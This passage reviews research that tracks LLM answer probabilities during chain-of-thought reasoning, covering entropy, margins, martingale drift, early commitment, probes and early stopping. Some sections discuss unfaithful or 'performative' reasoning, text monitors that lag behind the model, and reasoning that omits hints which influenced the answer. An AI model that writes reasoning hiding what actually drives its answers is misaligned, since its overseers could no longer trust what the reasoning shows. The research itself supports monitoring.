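Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues calculated these measures for sixteen open-weight models on four datasets: two of arithmetic word problems, one of multiple-choice science questions and one of competition algebra. The models had between 1.5 and 34 billion parameters, and their reasoning chains were limited to 600 tokens. The distributions came from sampled continuations, so the measures describe changes in the eventual answer. The formulas work equally well for answer scores, but the results may not apply to those scores or to newer models that reason for thousands of tokens.

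To test what entropy misses, they paired different models' reasoning traces on the same question, matching traces with similar entropy curves. Paired traces could still differ in which answer led, whether the correct answer led, and how the trace succeeded or failed. Their proof needs only two answers, because a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 throughout has the same entropy curve as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Since each pair came from two different models, the experiment doesn't show how often two traces from the same model differ in this way.

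Models with similar accuracy also reached their correct answers in different ways. In a "stable success", the correct answer is the most likely candidate throughout. In a "rescue", it trails at first and leads at the end, as 18 does in the baker trace. In a "detour success", it leads at the start and the end but falls behind at some point in between. A trace can also end on the correct answer by luck, when another answer is more likely at the last prefix.

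About two thirds of the variance in both effective support and the point of commitment was between traces from the same model and dataset. The paper interprets this as variation between individual traces, but the procedure sampled only one trace per question, so the figure also includes differences between easy and hard questions.

The sampling noise described earlier also adds false movement. If two answers each have an eventual probability of 0.5 at every prefix, their frequencies in 16 continuations per prefix would still differ between neighbouring prefixes by an average total variation of 0.14, giving a path length of about 2.1 over 15 steps. With a constant split of 0.95 to 0.05, the false movement per step would be only 0.06. Noise therefore adds less to the measured movement when the model strongly favours one answer than when it is evenly split.

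The quarter of model and dataset combinations with the highest accuracy for their dataset had fewer changes of leader, less movement per step and earlier commitment than average, though some of the difference in movement could be sampling noise. The quarter with the shortest chains showed the opposite pattern, which the paper presents as suited to efficiency. Those chains averaged 56 tokens, or about five checkpoints, and only 18.6% of their answers were correct, so it is hard to see the pattern as an advantage.

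Answer scores have no sampling noise of this kind. They also almost never tie exactly, whereas two equally likely answers tie about 20% of the time when 16 samples are drawn. The paper counts a tie as a separate state, so a move from 9–7 to 8–8 to 7–9 counts as two changes of leader.

### When to trust a change in the margin

Ideally, Li and colleagues would credit a reasoning step according to whether it made the model more likely to finish with the correct answer. Measuring that directly would require generating many continuations after each step, so they use the change in the immediate-answer margin as a substitute.

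Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the substitute has the right sign. Let vₖ be the eventual probability of the correct answer, and let D be the change in log[v / (1 − v)] over one step. The theorem states that the change in the margin, ΔM, differs from D by at most

Ξ = 2 × (εₖ + εₖ₊₁) + |log(cₖ₊₁ / cₖ)|

The readout error, ε, is the largest difference between a candidate's score and the logarithm of its eventual probability, after removing any constant that all candidates share. The shared constant doesn't matter because the margin subtracts scores, which cancels it. ε counts twice because the correct answer's score can be too high while its rivals' scores are too low. The coverage, c, is the share of the eventual wrong-answer probability that belongs to answers in the candidate set. Incomplete coverage doesn't distort the measured change in belief if c is the same before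 and after the step.

If the margin rises by 5 nats and the error is below 5, D must be positive. For mathematics problems, the method uses the sign of the margin change when the margin rises by at least 5 nats or falls by at least 3. Otherwise, it gives the step the same sign as the whole rollout. The theorem covers both rises and falls only if Ξ is below 3.

Over the four sentences of the baker trace, the margin for the answer 18 changes by −0.98, 2.48, −1.30 and 4.09 nats. None of these changes passes the thresholds, so the method would treat all four sentences as inconclusive, even though the highest-scoring answer changes three times. In training, the margin reversed the direction of credit for about 6% of tokens.

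The earlier comparison of scores with sampled answers gives a rough estimate of the error for the original baker trace after its first sentence. The immediate probabilities of 12, 18 and 13 were 0.60, 0.16 and 0.04, and the eventual ones were 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Their logarithms differ by 3.00, −1.78 and 0.69. The best shared constant still leaves an error of 2.39, which adds 4.78 nats to Ξ, before any contribution from the next prefix. The theorem would then guarantee nothing at a threshold of 3, though the sign could still be right because Ξ is a worst case.

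These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown when the method runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Ξ "is not directly evaluated by the online probe" and that choosing thresholds by experiment doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds. Estimating Ξ would require the continuations that the method is designed to avoid. A smaller study can check the signs of the largest changes by using the continuations recommended earlier for the prefixes around them.

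### Why the eventual answer doesn't drift on average

If the probability of an answer tends to rise as a model reasons, this may be a fault, because a rational reasoner who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. Whether this argument applies depends on which distribution the probability comes from.

Every continuation of a prefix begins with some next step r. Grouping the continuations by that step gives

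Eₖ(a) = Σ P(r | q, r₁…rₖ) × Eₖ₊₁(a, after r), summed over every possible next step r

The right-hand side averages the eventual probability over the possible next steps, weighting each by how often the model takes it. This average equals the eventual probability before the step. A quantity with this property is a martingale, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares to a player's holdings in a fair game. Li and colleagues give the same result for the probability of eventual success.

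The immediate-answer distribution doesn't have this property. The answer prompt stops the reasoning, so the immediate probability isn't an average over the model's possible next steps.

The weaker model from the previous section shows the difference. After it wrote that three trays hold 12 rolls, the answer 12 had an immediate probability of 0.80 and an eventual probability of 0.25. Suppose the model's next sentence settles whether it will add the six later rolls.

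| Next sentence | How often | Eventual probability of 12 | Immediate probability of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the six rolls | 75% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Leaves them out | 25% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average after the sentence | | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Before the sentence | | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The immediate probability falls by 0.525 on average, and anyone who knew the model could predict that average. The Doob decomposition, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* uses to value reasoning steps, separates a predictable trend from the unpredictable remainder. Here the trend is −0.525, and the remainder is −0.225 or +0.675, which averages zero. The trend arises because the prompt interrupts the model before it has finished the sum, so a drift in forced scores doesn't by itself show that the model updates its beliefs irrationally.

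The eventual distribution can't show irrational updating through drift either. The equation holds for every language model, including one that always argues for its first idea. It is more useful as a test of the measurement, because an average drift in sampled eventual answers points to one of three mistakes:

- The continuations used a different temperature or filter from the original traces.
- The researcher selected traces by their result. Among traces that end on 18, the probability of 18 rises on average even in a perfect martingale.
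- The cuts depended on later text. A cut at 90% of the length reveals that the reasoning is about to end, which the model's own probabilities at that point don't take into account.

The test has to use probabilities because the average log-odds can change even when the average probability doesn't. For example, if an eventual probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9 a third of the time and 0.3 otherwise, its average stays at 0.5, but the average log-odds rise from 0 to 0.17. The entropy of the eventual distribution can only fall or stay the same on average over the model's own next steps, so a falling entropy curve is not evidence of good reasoning.

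### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use predictable drift to look for belief entrenchment, a tendency to update towards an existing opinion whatever the evidence. For many pairs of earlier and later probabilities, they fit a line:

later − earlier = β₀ + β₁ × earlier + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high starting probabilities tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones. At a score of 0.10, a starting probability 0.20 higher predicts an update 0.02 higher.

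They tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a debate forum and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, but they didn't find this link for academic papers. All three negative scores came from the paper decisions under instructions to argue only for the existing belief. This fits the interpretation poorly, because those instructions should have produced the most entrenchment.

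The probabilities were also GPT-4o's own estimates as an independent observer, rather than answer scores or sampled frequencies. GPT-4o read the reasoning and stated a probability after each step. It could see the whole list of steps but was instructed to use only the earlier ones each time. He and colleagues found that other judges, including two people, broadly agreed with GPT-4o. The results are therefore less likely to reflect one judge's quirks, but this agreement doesn't show that the judges' probabilities match those of the model that wrote the reasoning.

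Applying the same regression to forced scores could also produce a high score when the probabilities of the eventual answers haven't changed. Suppose reasoning raises the immediate probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9 on one question and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 on another. The slope is 3, a very high score, but the probabilities of eventually answering "yes" could have been 0.9 and 0.1 from the start. In that case, the forced answers would only have become better predictions of the answers the reasoning would reach.

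Checking whether the added confidence is justified requires the correct answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that when the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. These figures are better evidence of unhelpful reasoning than a positive slope, because they take into account whether the answer was correct.

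Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property with exact option probabilities, though without reasoning between the answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. The average distribution drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. This feedback is also a concern in a chain of thought, where a number the model has just written can affect the next score.

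### Answers copied from the prefix

In the baker trace, the probability of 12 rises right after the model writes "12 rolls", and the probability of 18 rises right after "Six more make 18." The calculation may have made these answers more plausible, or the answer prompt may have led the model to repeat the latest number. The score correctly describes what the model would answer under either explanation, but it shows that the calculation itself mattered only if the first is right.

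*The Last Word Often Wins* tested this by taking chains with correct reasoning and replacing the final sentence with one that stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B answered correctly 99% of the time with the original ending, but always repeated the wrong answer when the ending stated one. Qwen3-14B repeated the wrong answer only 48% of the time, and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time.

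*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found much less copying. It inserted reasoning into a model's context after removing every sentence that declared an answer, and accuracy barely fell. When it replaced cues for the correct answer with cues for a wrong one, accuracy fell further, but the model chose that wrong answer only about 6–8% of the time. The two papers' results are compatible, because removing a conclusion may have little effect when the remaining reasoning supports the same answer, while a false conclusion in the last sentence can still override that reasoning.

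To check for copying, a trace study can begin by marking where each candidate first appears and whether the latest sentence mentions it. The third sentence of the baker trace names neither answer, yet the score for 12 rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A new mention can't explain that rise, although the model could still be copying from the earlier "12 rolls" in the context. In the original trace, 18 took the lead before the model had written it, which is stronger evidence against copying.

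For rises that do follow a mention, the researcher can edit the prefix and score the same candidates again.

| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Insert "A baker's dozen is 13 rolls." | Whether a mention alone raises 13 |
| Change the first sentence to "Three trays hold four rolls each." | Whether 12 rises without appearing in the text |
| Change it to "Three trays of four rolls are 13 rolls." | Whether the scores follow the written number or the calculation |

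The original first sentence tripled the odds of 12 against 18. If the remark about a baker's dozen multiplied the odds of 13 against 18 by 1.5, merely mentioning a number would probably explain only part of the rise in the odds of 12. If the remark also tripled the odds of 13, the researcher would have no reason to attribute the rise in the odds of 12 to the calculation.

Removing the result from the first sentence also removes a step the model may need, so a lower score for 12 doesn't prove copying. The false sum has the opposite problem, because the error may cause the model to give the whole sentence less weight. Agreement between several edits is more convincing than the result of any single edit. The researcher should test the edits on many traces, since an edited prefix is no longer text the model generated.

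## What answer scores along the reasoning have shown

Several studies have tracked answers through a model's reasoning, but nearly all avoided having to find candidates by using questions with listed options, scoring only the correct answer, or recording what the model wrote when interrupted. For example, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) followed the probability of each model's final choice among the listed options. The table compares its measurement with those of five papers from earlier sections.

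| Study | What it measured | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Probability of each option letter after every step | A given list |
| Boppana and colleagues | Probability of each option letter, compared with activation probes and a text monitor | A given list |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Probability of the finally chosen option after every step | A given list |
| Scalena and colleagues | A forced answer after every sentence, with a first-token probability | The model |
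| *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* | A forced answer after every sentence | A given list for letters and tools, the model for numbers and search queries |
| Lei and colleagues | Probability of the correct answer after the complete reasoning | The answer key |

CoVo, a 2025 training method that Yu and colleagues describe and adapt, is the method most similar to the five-step method. It samples several rollouts of a question, collects their different answers, and computes each answer's mean log-probability per token after every reasoning step. It then counts how often the rollout's own final answer scores best, so it keeps only which answer leads at each step. Averaging over tokens can also put a less likely answer in the lead, as it did with Darwin and Wallace.

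### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Yu and colleagues wanted to judge, without an answer key, whether a model's final answer was right. They used 5,603 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote one chain of thought per question, averaging fewer than ten steps. The researchers scored the option letters after each step, then averaged the probability of the model's final choice across the steps. A weighted version gives step i of T the weight exp(β × i / T), so later steps count more when β is positive.

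The table reports success as AUROC on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the generated text | 54.0 | 58.8 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
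| Share of steps at which the final answer leads | 70.6 | 64.8 | 77.5 | 84.5 |
| Mean probability of the final answer | 75.2 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 88.8 |
| Weighted mean probability | 75.9 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 89.2 |

Using probabilities instead of counting the steps where an answer led improved the AUROC by 3 to 13 points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, because the chains have so few steps that many have exactly the same share of leads. The advantage was smaller or absent for picking out wrong answers. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, counting was slightly better at this for both models.

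It is less clear that the whole trajectory matters. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose with β and levelled off between about 5 and 10. In the baker trace where the model reconsiders, the last of the four sentences gets 72% of the total weight at β = 5 and 92% at β = 10. The paper doesn't compare its averages with the option's probability after the last step alone, which would take one run of the network instead of one per step, so we don't know whether the earlier scores improve the prediction of correctness.

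On average, the correct answer had a higher probability throughout the chains that ended on it. This could simply be because a model starts out more confident on easy questions and answers more of them correctly. The experiment used one chain per question, so it can't show whether the scores would identify the better of two chains for the same question.

### When the answer settles

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports in its abstract that Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions, a figure that combines four very different tasks. The next table shows how often the answer never changed, before and after smoothing to remove brief changes.

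| Task | Never changed | Never changed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option letter | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Giving a number | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |

The answer changed in about four out of five cases on the number task, which is the closest to an open-ended question. The overall figure is low in large part because the model almost always chose the same tool before and after reasoning in the tool-choice task.

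The paper also reports that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. This is close to the average of the smoothed figures for the four tasks, while the unsmoothed figures average about 550. Smoothing increases the number because it removes brief late changes, so the last remaining change comes earlier.

An answer can also settle early and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed in 39% of cases, but accuracy was only 5%. On AIME 2026 competition problems, it never changed in 27% of cases, and accuracy was 73%.

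Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning that raises its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. They tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, while for gpt-oss-20b it came after 43% to 68%. During gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the mathematics problems, its confidence was mostly close to its starting or final level.

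In the main text, the paper defines confidence as the probability of the most likely next token, whichever answer that token begins, but in the appendix it uses the probability of the final answer's first token. These definitions can put the boundary in different places. If we treat each answer in the original baker trace as one token, the probability of the most likely answer goes from 0.30 to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.96, with the largest rise at the third sentence. The probability of 18, the final answer, goes from 0.24 to 0.16, 0.60 and 0.96, with the largest rise at the second. A study that reports a boundary should state which probability rose, and showing a curve for each candidate avoids the ambiguity.

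### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers and activation probes with a text monitor, using reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The monitor was the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, which named the answer that the text so far indicated, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, forced answers and probes matched the final answer far earlier than the monitor did. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The researchers measured the difference between the rate at which the monitor's accuracy rose and the rate for the other two methods. A difference near zero means the answer became recoverable from the text at the same rate as from the model.

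| Model and questions | Probes and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning has been called performative when the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS-120B. The model must give its best guess, while the monitor's instructions discourage it from working out the answer itself. If the model recalls the answer at the start and then writes out why the other options are wrong, the monitor will lag behind the model even if the reasoning is a genuine check.

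Scalena and colleagues conclude that model type matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict these results. But they kept only traces where the model would have answered incorrectly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This filter removes most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

How a model was trained also affects how often its answer changes during reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested eight models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of kinds where earlier work had found little benefit from a chain of thought. Distilled models, which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained directly to reason. In the distilled models, the probability of the final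 answer often rose sharply at the last step.

Part of that contrast may come from the answer prompt. Forced answers worked poorly in the smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 that Boppana and colleagues tested, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues used models from the same family. If an early interruption makes a model give a poor initial answer, the model will later appear to have changed its answer.

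### From an early answer to idle reasoning

*How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking beliefs could help separate reasoning that influences the answer from "fake reasoning manufactured to sound plausible". Some of the studies above go further and treat reasoning written after the answer settles as unnecessary. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* calls much of it redundant, and Scalena and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

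A high early score alone doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is unnecessary. Suppose a model reaches an answer halfway through each of 100 reasoning traces and spends the second half checking it. The halfway answer is right in 90 traces, and the check corrects eight of the ten errors, leaving two. In the other 92 traces the answer stays the same, so the score curves would be flat after the midpoint, and they could look the same if the second half did nothing.

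In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in option B, which follows Python 2 rules, rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. A program that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at how often the model openly reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Open doubt is therefore more common when the probe is less confident, but this doesn't show that the checks in the high-confidence traces had no effect. The selection also excludes any trace where a check lowered confidence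 below 90%. Within traces, they found no consistent tendency for these moments to come just before or just after a large change in the probe's output.

#### Changing the numbers

Scalena and colleagues tested the later reasoning more directly by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. They raised or lowered numbers by 1 to 5, then forced the model to give a new answer. They either kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary, or cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained.

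| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes after the boundary | Same answer, changes before it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more to the forced answer. But the comparison isn't balanced, because only the trace with later changes keeps any of its reasoning intact. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of cases, perhaps because the model copied a corrupted result.

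The experiment doesn't test whether the model catches mistakes later in its reasoning, because the model never continues after the error. A better test would corrupt a number before the boundary and let the model write the rest of the reasoning itself. If it often found the error and recovered the original answer, the later reasoning would be useful in a way that a flat curve doesn't show.

#### Stopping early

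If the reasoning after the answer settles did nothing, stopping there would leave accuracy unchanged. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect that point from the network's activations. On the MATH-500 problems, stopping at the classifier's first signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The classifier sometimes signals before the answer settles, which probably explains part of these losses, so they don't prove that the later reasoning was useful.

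Qwen3-4B shows a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. On questions with numeric answers, using a classifier to stop the model's reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when it saved 41% of the tokens and by 20.5 points when it saved 58%. The paper's text describes a loss of roughly 4% for a general classifier that saves 1,000 tokens, but its table lists losses of 7.7 points at 861 tokens and 19.2 points at 1,048. All these losses are multiples of 1.28 points, which implies a test set of only about 78 questions, so the smallest differences amount to one or two answers.

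Boppana and colleagues had more success on multiple choice. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping early can still make some answers wrong, as with the Python question, without lowering average accuracy much, because easy questions outnumber those where a late correction matters.

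#### Answers that come from the prompt

A model forced to answer early may compute its answer only after the interruption. The model processes every token of the answer prompt, and Boppana and colleagues note that this gives it a chance to combine information from the earlier text before answering.

Probes avoid this problem because they read the activations without adding a prompt. In the two large models, they also predicted the final answer early, so the prompt alone can't explain why answers to easy questions appear to settle quickly. But the researchers trained the probes to predict the model's eventual answer, which on an easy question can be predictable before the model has settled on one. A probe can also learn features that predict the answer but play no part in producing it.

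#### Repetition

Later reasoning can also affect the answer by repeating what the model has already found. In the experiment on competition problems mentioned earlier, Lei and colleagues put different combinations of text in Qwen3-8B's thinking block, including five to seven main conclusions the model had extracted from each chain of thought.

| Text in the thinking block | Average tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
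|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Conclusions only | 236 | 0.387 |
| Complete reasoning, then conclusions | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Random tokens, then conclusions | 16,967 | 0.127 |

Repeating the conclusions after the complete reasoning raised the probability by 0.033, although the repetition added no new information. Repeating the question as well raised it to 0.557. These are small differences on 60 problems, but they are a reason not to assume that redundant text has no effect. The network's raw attention scores for an earlier conclusion also fell as the distance to the answer grew. In a separate experiment, having models restate their conclusions three times while reasoning raised accuracy over ordinary reasoning in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.65 points.

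Replacing the reasoning with random tokens of the same length gave a far lower probability than using the conclusions alone, which helps to rule out the explanation that any long text would raise the probability. But nearly 17,000 random tokens are very strange input and may have disrupted the model in ways that ordinary irrelevant text wouldn't. Reasoning about a different problem would be a more natural control. The experiment also has no condition with an empty thinking block or with random tokens alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.512 came from the reasoning.

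If the conclusions include the final answer, the 0.387 may largely reflect copying. Lei and colleagues scored only the correct answer, and only after complete chains, so their results don't show when that answer became likely or which wrong answers were also likely.

#### Influence and honesty

A flat curve is also weak evidence that a model's reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

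In two of the distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during the reasoning even when the text never acknowledged the hint. In models trained directly to reason, that probability was usually high throughout, even when the text credited the hint. Whether the text acknowledges an important cause of the answer therefore doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

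Scalena and colleagues caution against concluding that the text after the boundary has no function. They suggest that it might adjust the model's confidence, help with a later question from the user, or matter when the model generates its answer in a different way. Only an experiment that changes or removes this text can show whether it matters.

### Which results apply to open-ended answers

The abrupt changes that Scalena and colleagues found are the most likely to carry over, because their mathematics problems had no listed options. However, the result covers only traces that passed the filters described earlier.

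They also compared pairs of gpt-oss-20b's traces for the same mathematics problem, collecting the confident intermediate answers that were later dropped in each trace. In the median case, 71% of the distinct answers collected from the two traces appeared in both. A candidate set built from forced answers in a few traces should therefore include many of the answers that matter in another trace, including some that no rollout ends on.

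The correctness scores of Yu and colleagues depend more heavily on being given a list of answer options. Every question within a benchmark has the same number of options, so a normalised score of 0.8 means about the same thing for each. Open-ended questions might have two candidates or twelve, and those candidates might cover very different shares of the probability. Yu and colleagues propose building the candidates from the model's most likely predictions at each step, but then the denominator of the normalised score would also change from step to step. It would be safer to start by averaging the unnormalised probability of the final answer, summed over its wordings.

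Probes that choose among A, B, C and D have no direct equivalent for open-ended answers. Scalena and colleagues' classifier is easier to adapt, because it predicts whether the model has no confident answer, a temporary one or its final one, without naming the answer. A text monitor can also work without a list of options if it is prompted to write the answer that the reasoning indicates.

Answers may settle earlier when a model sees a list of options, because it can sometimes recognise the right one before it could have produced it unaided. Qwen3-4B's answers stayed the same three times as often when the answer was an option letter as when it was a number. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions also covered different subjects. A direct test would give a model the same questions with and without the options and score the same answer strings after each step.
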